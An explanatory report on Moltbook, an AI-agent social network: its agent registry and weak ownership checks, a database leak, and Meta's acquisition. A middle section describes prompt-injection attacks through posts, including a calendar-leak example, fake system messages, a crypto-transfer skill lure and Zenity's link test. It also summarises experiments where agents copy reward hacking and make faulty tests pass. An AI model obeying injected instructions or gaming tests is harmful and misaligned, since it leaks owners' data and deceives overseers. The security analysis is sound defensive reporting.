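Suppose someone's agent is looking for a plumber and gets a message from another agent offering a local firm's services. The customer's agent needs to check whether it has dealt with this agent before, who is responsible if the plumber never turns up, and where to send a reply. A payment company that has never dealt with either agent also needs to check who they are. A registry therefore has to give each agent a lasting identity, tie that identity to a responsible person or company, let other agents find and reach the agent, and let outside services check its identity.

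*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compared five registry designs about five months before Moltbook launched. It adds the requirements that any tampering with an agent's description be detectable and that there be a way to withdraw access from an agent that other parties no longer trust.

### Registration and the API key

To register, an agent sends Moltbook a name and a one-line description, according to AgentBets, a guide for people who run betting agents. Moltbook sends back an API key, a link for claiming the agent, and a short code such as "reef-X4B2".

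At this point, Moltbook can verify only that a program, or a person typing a command, has sent it a request. The API key does provide a lasting identity, because the agent includes it in every later request and Moltbook attributes those requests to the same agent.

An agent's Moltbook identity belongs to the account, not to any particular software. The agent keeps its name, karma and posting history even if its owner switches to another language model, rewrites its personality file and moves everything to a new computer. An agent can also end up with two identities, as one agent did when it forgot its first account and opened a second. AgentBets warns owners to save the key immediately because Moltbook can't recover it.

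Moltbook kept its own copy of the key, so there were always at least two places from which somebody could steal it.

### The claim on X

The sign-up instructions on Moltbook's homepage, which Willison reproduced, end with "Tweet to verify ownership". The owner opens a claim link and posts a set message on X that includes a code. Moltbook finds the post and marks the agent as claimed.

This is an old way of proving control of something online. Singh and colleagues describe a similar check in the MCP Registry, a public list of tools that agents can use. To list a tool under a web domain, a publisher has to put a code in the domain's settings, which only someone who controls the domain can do.

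A successful claim shows that someone with the link controlled the X account at that moment. If the agent starts posting spam, people have a public account to complain to, and Moltbook can refuse further claims from that account. An owner with a well-known X account also has a reputation to lose.

Meta's Vishal Shah told employees that the registry tied agents to "human owners", but claiming an agent through an X account doesn't prove that. An X account can belong to a company or to somebody using a false name. One person can also open several accounts, so the fact that nearly every linked account had only one agent is weak evidence that each agent had a different owner. Moltbook added a human check only after the sale.

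The claim also doesn't show who controls the agent later. An owner could sell the API key the next day, and the X account would stay on the agent's profile. There may be no agent, since a person can register by hand, open the link and post the code without running a language model.

### Using a Moltbook identity elsewhere

Schlicht wanted other companies to rely on these identities. On 2 February, TBPN Digest (2026), which summarises interviews from a technology talk show, reported that he planned an agent identity service modelled on Facebook Login. Facebook Login lets people sign in to another company's app with their Facebook account, without giving that company their password.

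Moltbook had started building support for outside developers' apps and identity checks by the night of 31 January, when Wiz examined its database and found tables for both. Wiz also found 29,631 email addresses from people who had asked for early access to a product called "Build Apps for AI Agents".

AgentBets explains how the service worked. An agent that wanted to use, say, an election polling company first asked Moltbook for an identity token, a string that expired after an hour. The agent sent the token to the polling company, which passed it to Moltbook along with the company's own free developer key. Moltbook returned the agent's name, karma, number of posts and registration date, and whether it counted as verified. The polling company never saw the agent's API key.

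The company learns that somebody with access to the agent's API key obtained this token within the past hour. It also receives Moltbook's record of the agent, which is only as reliable as the earlier steps. In AgentBets' example, "verified" means somebody claimed the agent on X. The reply doesn't include the owner's X handle, although Moltbook showed it on the agent's public profile.

Another weakness in the design AgentBets describes is that nothing in its example ties a token to the service that receives it. A dishonest polling company could use the token to pose as the agent on another service until the token's one-hour lifetime ended. AgentBets says the short lifetime limits the damage if somebody intercepts a token, and it advises against relying on Moltbook alone for anything that needs strong security.

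The guide also suggests using karma to screen agents, and its sample code rejects any agent with less than 100 karma. Karma was a poor measure of trustworthiness because scripts could vote. One record that Wiz published from the database belongs to an agent with 502,223 karma and 18 followers.

Some outside developers built on Moltbook's accounts. *Complete agent authentication*, from the crypto token platform Bags, describes a login in which the agent published a code in a Moltbook post and gave Bags the post's ID. This login didn't use Moltbook's identity tokens. HOL listed Moltbook agents alongside others in its own registry and could use their karma and their owners' X handles to calculate a trust score. Such documentation is good evidence that developers built these features, but it doesn't show whether many agents used them.

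### A test for machines

In early February, the Wired reporter Reece Rogers joined Moltbook by posing as an agent. Rogers copied the commands from the site's instructions for agents and used them to post directly. No step in registration could have prevented this, because the commands work the same whether a person or a model sends them.

Moltbook responded with a reverse CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for a language model and awkward for a person. Ordinary CAPTCHAs, such as reading distorted letters, are easy for people and hard for programs. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) dates the introduction of the reverse CAPTCHA to early February.

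For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, researchers gave their own agents instructions for passing Moltbook's test. An agent that tried to post or comment might receive a short maths problem with stray symbols among the words. It had to find two numbers, work out whether to add, subtract, multiply or divide them, and return the answer to two decimal places within five minutes. For example, if a lobster swam at 20 metres a second and then sped up by five, the answer would be "25.00". Moltbook suspended accounts that failed ten times.

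10a Labs point out that a person can solve the puzzle by hand or give it to a language model. Five minutes is enough time for either. An ordinary script might also solve at least the simpler problems by removing the symbols and searching for number words. Even if only a language model could solve the puzzle, a correct answer wouldn't show who wrote the post, because a person could write every word and use a chatbot just for the arithmetic.

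The test could still make mass posting a little harder. On 31 January two accounts, probably under one person's control, published 7,179 spam posts, including 4,999 in a single minute. 10a Labs describes this as people getting around Moltbook's verification, but also notes that it happened before the test existed. The incident is therefore evidence of how bad spam was without a test, but can't be used to judge how well the test worked.

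*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) gives some idea of the cost. Xu and Li had eight language models answer 100 questions about written reports. The models were right 96.5% of the time and used an average of 1,647 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer. At that rate, solving 5,000 puzzles would take about 8.2 million tokens, perhaps a few dollars' worth from a cheap model. Moltbook's puzzles were shorter and presumably cost less. An expense that small might discourage a casual prankster, but would be unlikely to deter someone promoting a cryptocurrency.

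At least one account that was almost certainly automated also failed the test. *Autoreflection* (2026) follows eudaemon_0, a well-known agent that wrote 6,224 comments in 11 days, nearly half of them within five seconds of the one before. Moltbook briefly suspended it for failing the test. According to the paper, an agent with strict enough security couldn't answer such a challenge, because it would refuse to act on instructions that arrived with content from the site. Such an agent could therefore fail a test that a person using a chatbot could pass.

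Xu and Li are trying to solve a narrower problem than Moltbook was, which is how websites can tell agents from simple scripts. They count a client as an agent if a model's output helps it interpret information, choose an action or produce a response. They also tried to recognise agents by their behaviour, recording 720 visits to shopping sites by 12 people and nine automated set-ups. Their classifiers were right 95.8% of the time on average. Better versions of these methods might have kept some scripts off Moltbook, but Moltbook couldn't have used them to determine how much a person was involved in a post.

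That is partly because there is no clear boundary between the two. In an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2026), Harlan Stewart, who traced several of the fake screenshots, described a "middle thing" in which a person chooses the topic and an AI writes the text. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* includes data collected well after the test was introduced, but still could not determine whether a given agent was acting alone, following a person's directions or actually a person.

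### The exposed database

On 31 January, 404 Media reported that an open database let anyone take control of agents on Moltbook and post whatever they wanted. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly had found the problem. Wiz found it independently and contacted Moltbook that evening.

Moltbook stored its data with an outside database service. Websites that use this service normally include a public database key in their pages, which is safe as long as access rules limit what each visitor can see. Moltbook hadn't set up those rules, so anyone with the public key could access the whole database.

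Wiz counted about 4.75 million exposed records, including the API keys of all 1.5 million registered agents, about 35,000 email addresses, and 4,060 private conversations between agents. In some of these conversations, agents had shared credentials for other services, such as OpenAI API keys.

Some news reports put the number of email addresses at 35,000 and others at about 6,000, probably because the larger figure includes 29,631 addresses from the waiting list for the developer product. The remaining 5,000 to 6,000 would belong to agents' owners.

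Visitors could change the data as well as read it. Even after Moltbook blocked access to the most sensitive tables, Wiz could edit any post. An attacker could have rewritten a popular post and left the original agent's name on it.

Moltbook fixed all this in just under three hours. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC, and Moltbook had secured the API keys and owners' details by 23:29. It protected the private messages at 00:13 and stopped outsiders from editing posts at 00:44. Wiz then found more exposed tables, including the waiting list, and Moltbook closed the last of them at 01:00.

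SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that there was no evidence of anyone exploiting the data before the fix. This is only mildly reassuring, because a post made with a stolen key would look like an ordinary post by the agent in Moltbook's records. Two groups of researchers also found the hole independently within four days of the launch, so an attacker could have found it too.

Leaking its API keys is about the worst thing that can happen to a registry, because the key is all that distinguishes an agent from an impostor. Tenable, a security firm, lists impersonation among the main dangers of the leak. A thief who copied an agent's key during the leak could post under the agent's name and, once the identity service was running, request tokens and sign in to other companies' sites. Those companies would receive the agent's real name and karma, and confirmation that it was verified, because the owner's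 claim was still on file. A stolen key would be more useful if the agent had a good reputation.

Securing the database didn't disable keys that someone had already copied, so Moltbook canceled every key during the outage that followed. New keys gave owners back control of their agents but didn't make it possible to tell who had written the posts from the site's first days.

The leak also exposed the links and codes for claiming agents, so an outsider could presumably have attached an X account to any agent whose owner hadn't yet claimed it.

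A different design would have reduced the damage. MoltAuth, an outside developer's project, gave each agent a private key to sign its requests and a matching public key, which is all a website needs to check the signatures. Someone who copied the website's database would get the public keys, which can't be used to impersonate an agent. But an intruder who could also write to the database might have replaced an agent's public key with another.

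### Agent2Agent and ERC-8004

In 2026, the best-known alternative to Moltbook for identifying agents was Agent2Agent (A2A), a set of rules for communication between agents. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. The text of its first stable version became final on 12 March 2026, two days after Meta confirmed the Moltbook purchase, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026). More than 150 organisations supported A2A by April, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026).

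ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single company controls. The documentation for Base, a blockchain started by the crypto exchange Coinbase, includes instructions for using ERC-8004 to register agents and sign them in to other services.

| | Moltbook | Agent2Agent | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of identity | An API key, with a copy at Moltbook | Control of a web domain | A private key that stays with the agent |
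| Who answers for the agent | Holder of an X account | Owner of the domain | Holder of a crypto wallet |
| How others find it | Through Moltbook | At a fixed address on the domain, or through a registry | Through a public registry |
| Proof that a language model is at work | None | None | None |

In A2A, each agent has an Agent Card, a small file at a standard address on its owner's website. The card gives the agent's name and skills, where to send it work, and how to log in. In Ghumare's example, a planning agent needs a driving route from a mapping company's agent it has never dealt with. It downloads the card from the company's site, checks that the mapping agent can plan routes, and sends it the job. The web's normal security confirms that the card came from that domain. The owner can also sign the card, which makes tampering easier to detect, but specification.website's *A2A agent cards*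 lists signatures as optional.

A2A does less to identify the agent that asks for the work. Singh and colleagues explain that this agent must obtain login details separately before making its request. Moltbook's identity token was meant to remove that step by letting an agent use one Moltbook account for every participating service.

ERC-8004 offers something closer to Moltbook's service. The agent asks a website for a single-use random number, then signs a message containing that number, the website's address and the agent's registry entry. The website checks the signature and lets the agent in. A dishonest website can't reuse the message elsewhere, because the message names the site it was meant for, and the agent never hands over its private key. But a crypto wallet can be anonymous, so ERC-8004 is no better than Moltbook at identifying a responsible person, and arguably worse.

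Each of these schemes can identify an account without showing what is using it. Xu and Li make the same criticism of Web Bot Auth, another system in use in 2026, which lets websites check the signatures on agents' requests. An ordinary script can hold a valid key too.

### What was new

Most of Moltbook's parts already existed. Other companies had long used posted codes to verify ownership and let people sign in to many services with one account. By August 2025, Singh and colleagues had compared five agent registries and mentioned ERC-8004 as a possible addition to one. Several of these designs had much stronger security than Moltbook. Microsoft's, for instance, lets a company control what each of its agents may do.

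Moltbook differed mainly in the agents it covered. An A2A agent needs a web address where it can receive requests, and Microsoft's directory is for businesses. A typical OpenClaw agent runs on somebody's home computer and has no public address. Moltbook could still list it because the agent contacted the site on each heartbeat and could pick up its messages then. Meta's phrase "always-on directory" fits the list, but an agent might take half an hour or several hours to notice a message, depending on its settings.

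Joining was also very easy. The owner sent one chat message and posted once on X, and the agent did the rest. The forum gave people a reason to join, which would have been hard to do with a registry alone.

Moltbook was a fairly basic way to find an agent for a particular job. An A2A card has to list the agent's skills in a standard format that other agents can search. At registration, a Moltbook agent supplied only a name and a description in its own words, so the customer's agent in the earlier example would have had to read through descriptions looking for one that mentioned plumbing.

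Meta's claim that the directory is "a novel step" is therefore fair if it meant signing up large numbers of privately owned agents. Shah's statement that the agents were "verified" is much harder to defend. The registry's most original feature, how easy it was to join, was also a large part of why verification was so weak.

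## What can go wrong when agents read one another's posts?

An agent on Moltbook reads text written by strangers and may treat some of it as instructions. Researchers found thousands of malicious posts there, and one group got live agents around the world to open a link. None of the researchers confirmed that a post had caused an owner to lose money or data. Whoever runs the site can also instruct every agent that visits, and agents may copy each other's bad behaviour.

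### How a post becomes an instruction

A language model receives its owner's request, its own notes and the web page it has opened as one long stretch of text. It can't reliably tell which parts come from its owner, and prompt injection exploits this. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three abilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to text that outsiders can write, and a way to send information out.

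Suppose Anna's agent can read her calendar and visits Moltbook. Somebody posts a friendly thread about scheduling that asks every agent to reply with its owner's next appointment. On its next heartbeat, Anna's agent reads the thread, treats the request as part of its job, checks the calendar and comments "Dentist, Tuesday at 3". The agent used only the access Anna gave it, so nobody had to break into anything, and she may never see the comment.

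Taking away any one of the three abilities would have prevented the leak. Without access to the calendar, the agent would have had nothing to reveal. If it read only Anna's messages, it would never have seen the request, and if it couldn't post or send anything, the appointment would have stayed on her computer. A real attacker would ask for a password rather than an appointment.

An agent that uses Moltbook as intended already has two of these abilities, since it reads strangers' posts and can publish its own. The owner's main choice is how much private data to let it see.

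The agent might ignore the request, but Willison points out that a model doesn't behave the same way every time and attackers can phrase an instruction in endless ways. A network also gives attackers many targets at once. About 4,000 agents were active just before the sale, so a post that fooled one in a hundred of them would have worked on 40.

OpenClaw's memory may make matters worse. Platformer quotes researchers at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, who argue that an attacker could split an instruction into harmless-looking pieces. The agent would save each piece in its notes and act only later, when it put them together.

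There is some experimental evidence for a simpler version of this. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) found that misinformation an agent read during a heartbeat entered its memory without the owner noticing and influenced what it did in later sessions. The researchers used the 24 January version of OpenClaw and didn't test agents on the live site. A later update removes the record of heartbeats in which the agent had nothing to report, which may have reduced the problem.

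### Attacks on the live site

*When Agents Talk*, a study by 10a Labs, classified 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first 17 days and labelled 3,378 of them, or 1.5%, as malicious. These included scams, prompt injections and attempts to steal passwords or API keys. One post offered free access to a Claude model through a stranger's server, which could have let the stranger read everything an agent sent through it. In one of the spam floods of 31 January, 1,884 posts carried a fake system message telling agents to upvote and follow. The study labelled 18% of posts as harmful, mostly for "manipulative" rhetoric, the category on which the classifier and human reviewers disagreed most often.

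Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes a more elaborate attempt. An agent claimed that its owner abused it and that it was publishing the owner's cryptocurrency key in revenge. The story seems to have been meant to draw other agents to the account's other threads, which contained a prompt injection with instructions to create a skill for transferring cryptocurrency without asking for confirmation. Some agents explained the trick in the comments and warned others. Zenity, a security company, had not verified whether the attack succeeded.

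10a Labs measured what agents might have read, but not what they did afterwards. A Tenable researcher who posed as a bot also saw injection attempts, but no sign that attackers were compromising agents in large numbers. However, a theft would happen on the owner's computer or in a connected account, and might leave no trace on Moltbook.

There is firmer evidence of malware on ClawHub, a public library of OpenClaw skills. Nolan reports that OpenSourceMalware found 14 fake skills there that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected computers. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 48.4% of the links on Moltbook led to ClawHub, so agents had many chances to find skills there. That figure doesn't distinguish safe skills from malicious ones.

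### A test on live agents

Zenity Labs also tested whether posts could change what agents on Moltbook did. *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes how Zenity posted links to a harmless page that recorded each visitor's internet address.

The researchers first tested posts on their own agents, using a copy of Moltbook's feed. The agents mostly ignored crude prompt injections and posts that looked like spam. They responded better to stories, such as an account of auditing the "Agent Mesh", and to posts that ended with an open question. The researchers then posted variations from several accounts, which upvoted one another. In less than a week, the page received over 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 addresses in over 70 countries. Other agents also published their own versions of the posts.

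This test shows that an outsider could easily reach many real agents and get them to open a link. It is weaker evidence that the agents would have done something harmful, because opening links is a normal part of reading a forum, and an agent that opens one may still refuse to hand over a password. Zenity's claim that an attacker could have used much worse instructions is plausible, since the linked page could contain more text aimed at the agent, but the test stopped before that point.

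Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Agents in the Wild* that persuasion works better than crude prompt injection. They searched nine days of posts and comments for attack patterns and classed 31.9% of the attacks as social engineering (manipulation through persuasion or deceit) and only 3.7% as prompt injection. But their evidence that persuasion was more effective is poor, because it relies partly on upvotes, many of which were probably cast by scripts.

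### The heartbeat as a point of control

An attacker who posts on Moltbook has to compete for attention. Zenity's posts stayed in the feed of new posts for only five to ten minutes before newer ones replaced them. Moltbook's operator can reach agents much more easily, because each visiting agent downloads the site's checklist and has a standing instruction to follow it.

In the week Moltbook launched, Willison warned about both a dishonest site owner and a hacked site. The site owner or a hacker could add a step to the agents' instructions that used whatever access people had given their agents. People who had read the original instructions would have no particular reason to check them again.

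Posting dropped after the operators rewrote the checklist in March, which suggests how powerful this channel is. Their February ban on cryptocurrency promotion, in the main instruction file, had a less certain effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that cryptocurrency posts on m/general fell from about 24,000 a day to 4,200. But posting fell overall, and cryptocurrency's share of the board fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%.

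The sale gave Meta control of this channel. Moltbook had agents add a line to their checklists that pointed to an address on moltbook.com, so they would keep fetching instructions from there after the sale. Their human owners didn't have to agree, or even know about the sale. Meta could use the channel to warn agents about a malicious skill, but it could also ask them to recommend a product or report which other services their owners use.

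That kind of misuse is possible, but none of the research described here found Schlicht or Meta doing it. Meta has far more security staff than Moltbook had, so a break-in is probably less likely, but it also has more commercial uses for the channel. The channel's influence is limited because a model can refuse an instruction and an owner can delete the line. Moltbook could reduce the risk further by having each agent keep a fixed copy of the checklist and ask its owner before accepting a new version.

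### Whether agents object to risky instructions

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, examined whether agents challenge one another's instructions, using a sample of 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents. They counted a post as "action-inducing" if it contained any word or phrase from a list that included "run", "use", "should", "must" and "how to". By this definition, 7,173 posts (18.4%) contained potentially risky instructions.

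The definition is so broad that a post asking what other agents use for email would count, yet it might miss a dangerous request in unusual wording. The 18.4% therefore measures how common instructions and advice were, and is little evidence of danger.

Manik and Wang also sorted the comments by keywords, counting one as an objection if it contained wording such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this". Most comments neither objected to the post nor endorsed it. Objections made up a larger share of replies to action-inducing posts than to other posts, but the paper shows the rates in a chart without stating them in the text. Manik and Wang call the difference significant, although their methods and results sections describe no statistical test. They interpret it as an early form of social regulation. A simpler explanation is that posts about running software attract comments about software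 risks, which often contain the word "risky".

Zhang and colleagues classified replies to posts that they had flagged as attacks. They classed 7.5% of the replies as defensive and 4.9% as compliant, while 17% discussed the attack as an interesting philosophical idea. A compliant reply doesn't prove that the agent carried out the instruction in the post.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence of agents enforcing norms. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments had received a downvote. The ten accounts with the most harmful content together had 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. The studies are compatible if some agents wrote warnings that had little effect. A comment calling a post dangerous didn't make Moltbook's feed hide the post, and an agent could read the post without reading the comments.

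### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests whether agents copy one another's misconduct. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and wrote down the design and predictions before each experiment. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and the rest ran on five other commercial models.

Each agent got a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail it. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by having the program return the wrong answer for that one input.

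When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid's two explanations are that the "accepted" label acts as permission and that the record supplies working code to imitate. The second would explain why agents copied even rejected cheats.

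Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. The cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rules.

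These results are only indirect evidence about Moltbook. Vaid's agents were all working on the same kind of problem, so they could use a teammate's cheat right away, while a typical Moltbook post had nothing to do with the reader's current task. Moltbook also had no automatic check that marked conduct as accepted. Upvotes are the nearest equivalent, but Li and colleagues found that agents didn't move towards the subjects of their most popular posts.

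The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But many Moltbook agents ran on earlier versions of Claude, and Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

Ideas can spread between agents too. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues gave one agent in a team of six a belief and a drive to pass it on, then checked whether the others wrote the belief into their own memory files. A love of whales spread more easily than harmful ideas such as AI supremacy, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted completely. A short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. Agents with no task of their own were more susceptible, which could matter for an OpenClaw agent browsing Moltbook between jobs. The researchers call the risk real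 but currently limited.

### What known owners would change

A registry that reliably linked agents to people could help because a few accounts seem to cause much of the trouble. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*, researchers traced most of the prompt injection they observed on Moltbook to one malicious actor. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that ten of 30,528 authors produced 20.5% of the content that their classifier labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious. If Moltbook knew who was behind such accounts, it could ban the person and refuse to register their next agent.

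Knowing who owns an agent would also help when it misbehaves without the owner's knowledge. If a prompt injection had taken over Anna's agent, the registry could show whom to contact, and she could disconnect it. A quick response could matter, because in Vaid's experiments a warning cut cheating to 20% if it came before anyone had approved the cheat, but 82% of agents still cheated if it came afterward.

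Moltbook's registry wasn't good enough for most of this. Of the X accounts linked to its agents, 71.1% had neither a profile picture nor a description, and Zenity easily created extra accounts for its test. A stricter check would make repeat offences harder, but it wouldn't stop an honest owner's agent from obeying a malicious post. It would also make owners' details a more attractive target, as the exposed database had already shown.

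The heartbeat risk comes from the person at the site who edits the checklist, so a registry that identifies agents' owners does nothing about it. As a registry attracts more agents, that person can instruct more of them.

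## Why did Meta want Moltbook?

Meta probably wanted Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr to work on its own agents, and it became more interested after OpenAI hired a developer Meta had wanted more than them. Meta has never fully explained the purchase. In March 2026, commentators also cited Moltbook's registry, shopping by AI agents, and publicity as possible reasons.

### The founders

Sarah Perez of TechCrunch thought the deal was an acqui-hire. In her view, Meta had little use for a network of bots but wanted to hire people who enjoyed experimenting with groups of agents. If she was right, Meta would have put the founders to work on its own products and let Moltbook decline.

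On 28 January, the day Moltbook launched, Mark Zuckerberg said on Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) that "a single very talented person" could now do projects that used to need big teams. He said he wanted as many of these people as possible to choose Meta. Schlicht fits this description quite well. According to TBPN Digest's *Matt Schlicht built Moltbook in a weekend* (2026), he posted the site, it sat idle for three hours, and then its traffic grew tenfold. Investors were calling him during the interview. Had he taken their money, hiring him would have become harder and more expensive, so Meta had a reason to move quickly.

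The founders had also built a business on one of Meta's platforms. In *Octane AI for Shopify*, Parr announced a product that let online shops use Facebook Messenger to answer customers' questions, recommend products and win back shoppers who had abandoned their carts. According to TBPN Digest, Schlicht said the Messenger bot business failed partly because large language models didn't exist yet. By 2026 they did, and Meta was testing business agents that did much the same job.

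Gizmodo's *Mark Zuckerberg Decides Meta Needs More Slop* was unimpressed by the founders' technical skill, since an AI had written Moltbook and Schlicht was also using AI to fix its security flaws. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, thought "anyone could have created that", though he gave Schlicht credit for having the idea so quickly and releasing it. These criticisms matter less if Meta wanted someone to think up products and release them fast than if it wanted a security engineer.

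Octane AI's outside investors may explain why Meta bought the website instead of simply hiring the two men.

### The registry

The only explanation from inside Meta is Vishal Shah's message to employees, which praised the Moltbook team for creating a registry of verified agents with known owners. Noles (2026) makes the fullest case for accepting this explanation in *Meta Just Purchased Moltbook, a Social Network Run by Bots*. He expects agents to work over long periods and across many products, so each will need a lasting identity, a known owner, and a way to find other agents it can work with. He thinks the company that provides these could matter as much as the one that builds the best model, and that Meta suits the role because it already runs social networks and identity systems. MediaPost's *Why Meta's Moltbook Acquisition Changes All* likewise describes Meta as buying infrastructure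 for other companies' agents.

Meta might also need a registry of agents for its own apps. In a February interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for OpenClaw*), Steinberger said that social platforms would need some rethinking if people's agents got their own Instagram profiles. He wanted a clear label on anything an agent did for its owner. Instagram could apply such labels more easily if it had a reliable list of agents.

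But Moltbook's list wasn't reliable, because its checks were weak. Meta already had billions of user accounts, and linking an agent to one would identify its owner at least as well as a post on a competitor's network. Gizmodo dismissed Shah's description as "vague handwaving".

Meta may have valued the registry for the experience Schlicht and Parr gained from running it. Moltbook had persuaded thousands of strangers to register privately owned agents, and the two founders had seen what made people join and how spammers abused the system. In that case, the registry was mainly a reason to hire them. If Meta wanted the registry itself, it should have kept the accounts, tightened the checks on owners, and let other companies' agents use the list.

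### OpenAI and the loss of Steinberger

Steinberger was in an unusually strong position when the big AI companies approached him. He had spent 13 years building PSPDFKit, which makes software for handling PDF files, and his 2023 exit was reportedly worth €100 million (Roytburg, 2026, *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*). He told Fridman that he was losing $10,000 to $20,000 a month on OpenClaw, which he could afford. He could have raised money for a new company but didn't want to be a chief executive again. Of the large AI labs, he found Meta and OpenAI the most interesting.

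Zuckerberg messaged Steinberger on WhatsApp to ask when they could have a call. Steinberger, who dislikes calendar entries, suggested talking right away, and Zuckerberg asked for ten minutes to finish some coding. They then argued for about ten minutes over whether Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex was the better coding tool. Zuckerberg and a colleague used OpenClaw for most of a week and sent Steinberger notes on what they liked and what needed changing. Steinberger was flattered, and said OpenAI hadn't done the same. OpenAI tempted him with very fast computing, but he had agreed to keep the details secret.

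His condition for either company was that OpenClaw stay open source. He suggested it might work like Chromium, the free code Google uses to build its Chrome browser.

OpenAI's Sam Altman announced on 15 February that Steinberger was joining the company. Heath's *How did Meta lose the ClawFather?* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said Meta had offered more money. Steinberger wrote on his site that he and OpenAI shared a vision, and that he needed the latest models to build an agent "even my mum can use". OpenClaw would move to an independent foundation with OpenAI's support. The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents* quotes Altman as calling the future "extremely multi-agent".

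Meta confirmed the Moltbook purchase 23 days later. Gizmodo wrote that Meta had "settled for" Moltbook's founders after failing to get Steinberger. Perez gave this as a second possible motive and wondered whether it was petty. The Next Web observed that the two companies had each taken one half of the same experiment.

Asked about Moltbook on Instagram about a month before the sale, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said he didn't "find it particularly interesting", according to Gizmodo. Steinberger was weighing up his offers around then, so Meta may have become interested in Moltbook only after losing him. But the founders were going to Alexandr Wang's division, MSL, and The Next Web notes reports that Wang had clashed with Bosworth over the direction of Meta's AI work. Wang may have liked Moltbook from the start.

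Altman had doubts too. Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Altman dismisses Moltbook as likely fad* (2026) quotes him as saying at a conference on 3 February, "Moltbook maybe (is a passing fad) but OpenClaw is not." He expected software that could both write code and operate a computer to last. Twelve days later he announced that he had hired Steinberger, who made OpenClaw. Altman may already have been courting Steinberger when he praised OpenClaw, so he may not have been a neutral judge, but the hire suggests he meant the praise.

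If Altman was right, Moltbook was a poor substitute for OpenClaw, because OpenClaw's creator could help a company build a personal assistant much more than the creators of a forum where OpenClaw agents post. The developer Manton Reece (2026) similarly wrote that he wasn't sure Moltbook fitted at Meta the way OpenClaw might have.

However, losing Steinberger didn't cut Meta off from his software. *OpenClaw's creator on joining OpenAI and what's next* (Heath, 2026) reports that he insisted in late March that the project would be a "little Switzerland", so Meta could presumably use the code like anyone else. But Meta had missed out on a well-known person from the OpenClaw world, and Schlicht and Parr were probably the best known of those still available.

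Meta might have bought Moltbook even if Steinberger had said yes. Before either deal, Zuckerberg told investors on the January call that agents were starting to "really work". OpenAI also kept buying companies after Steinberger joined. Fortune noted that OpenAI announced its purchase of Promptfoo, which tests agents for security risks, in the same week as the Moltbook deal. Cyprus Mail saw the Moltbook deal as part of a general race for people and technology. So the loss of Steinberger probably explains the deal's timing better than it explains Meta's interest in agents.

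### Shopping agents and advertising

Advertising brought in $58.1 billion, or 97%, of Meta's $59.9 billion in revenue in the last quarter of 2025. Most of that money comes from adverts people see as they scroll. UnHerd argued that the Moltbook deal was about a different kind of internet, in which a person says what they want and an agent deals with other agents to get it. People who shop that way see fewer adverts. Perez thought Meta could make up for this by running the system that determines which agents talk to each other. She called it an "agent graph" and compared it to Facebook's "friend graph", a map of who knows whom.

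Suppose Maya wants a green wool jumper for no more than $85, preferably from a small shop. She tells her agent, which asks a registry for the agents of small shops that sell knitwear and deliver to her city. The registry returns 40, and her agent contacts them all. Each shop's agent then looks hers up in the registry to check that it belongs to a real customer and isn't a competitor's program trying to find out what discounts the shop offers.

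Most of the shops have nothing suitable. One has the right jumper for $95, and its agent offers it for $80 if Maya can wait a week. Maya isn't in a hurry, so her agent asks her to approve the purchase and then pays. If the jumper never arrives, the registry's record shows who is responsible for the shop's agent.

The registry comes in at the beginning, when the agents find each other, and again when they check each other's identity. The negotiation and the payment could take place entirely outside it. Several companies could earn money from the sale:

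| Company | What it could charge for |
|---|---|
| Registry operator | Listing the shop, ranking it higher, checking identities, or a share of the sale |
| Provider of Maya's agent | A subscription from Maya, or a commission from the shop |
| Provider of the shop's agent | A monthly fee, or a fee for each conversation |
| Payment company | A percentage of the payment |

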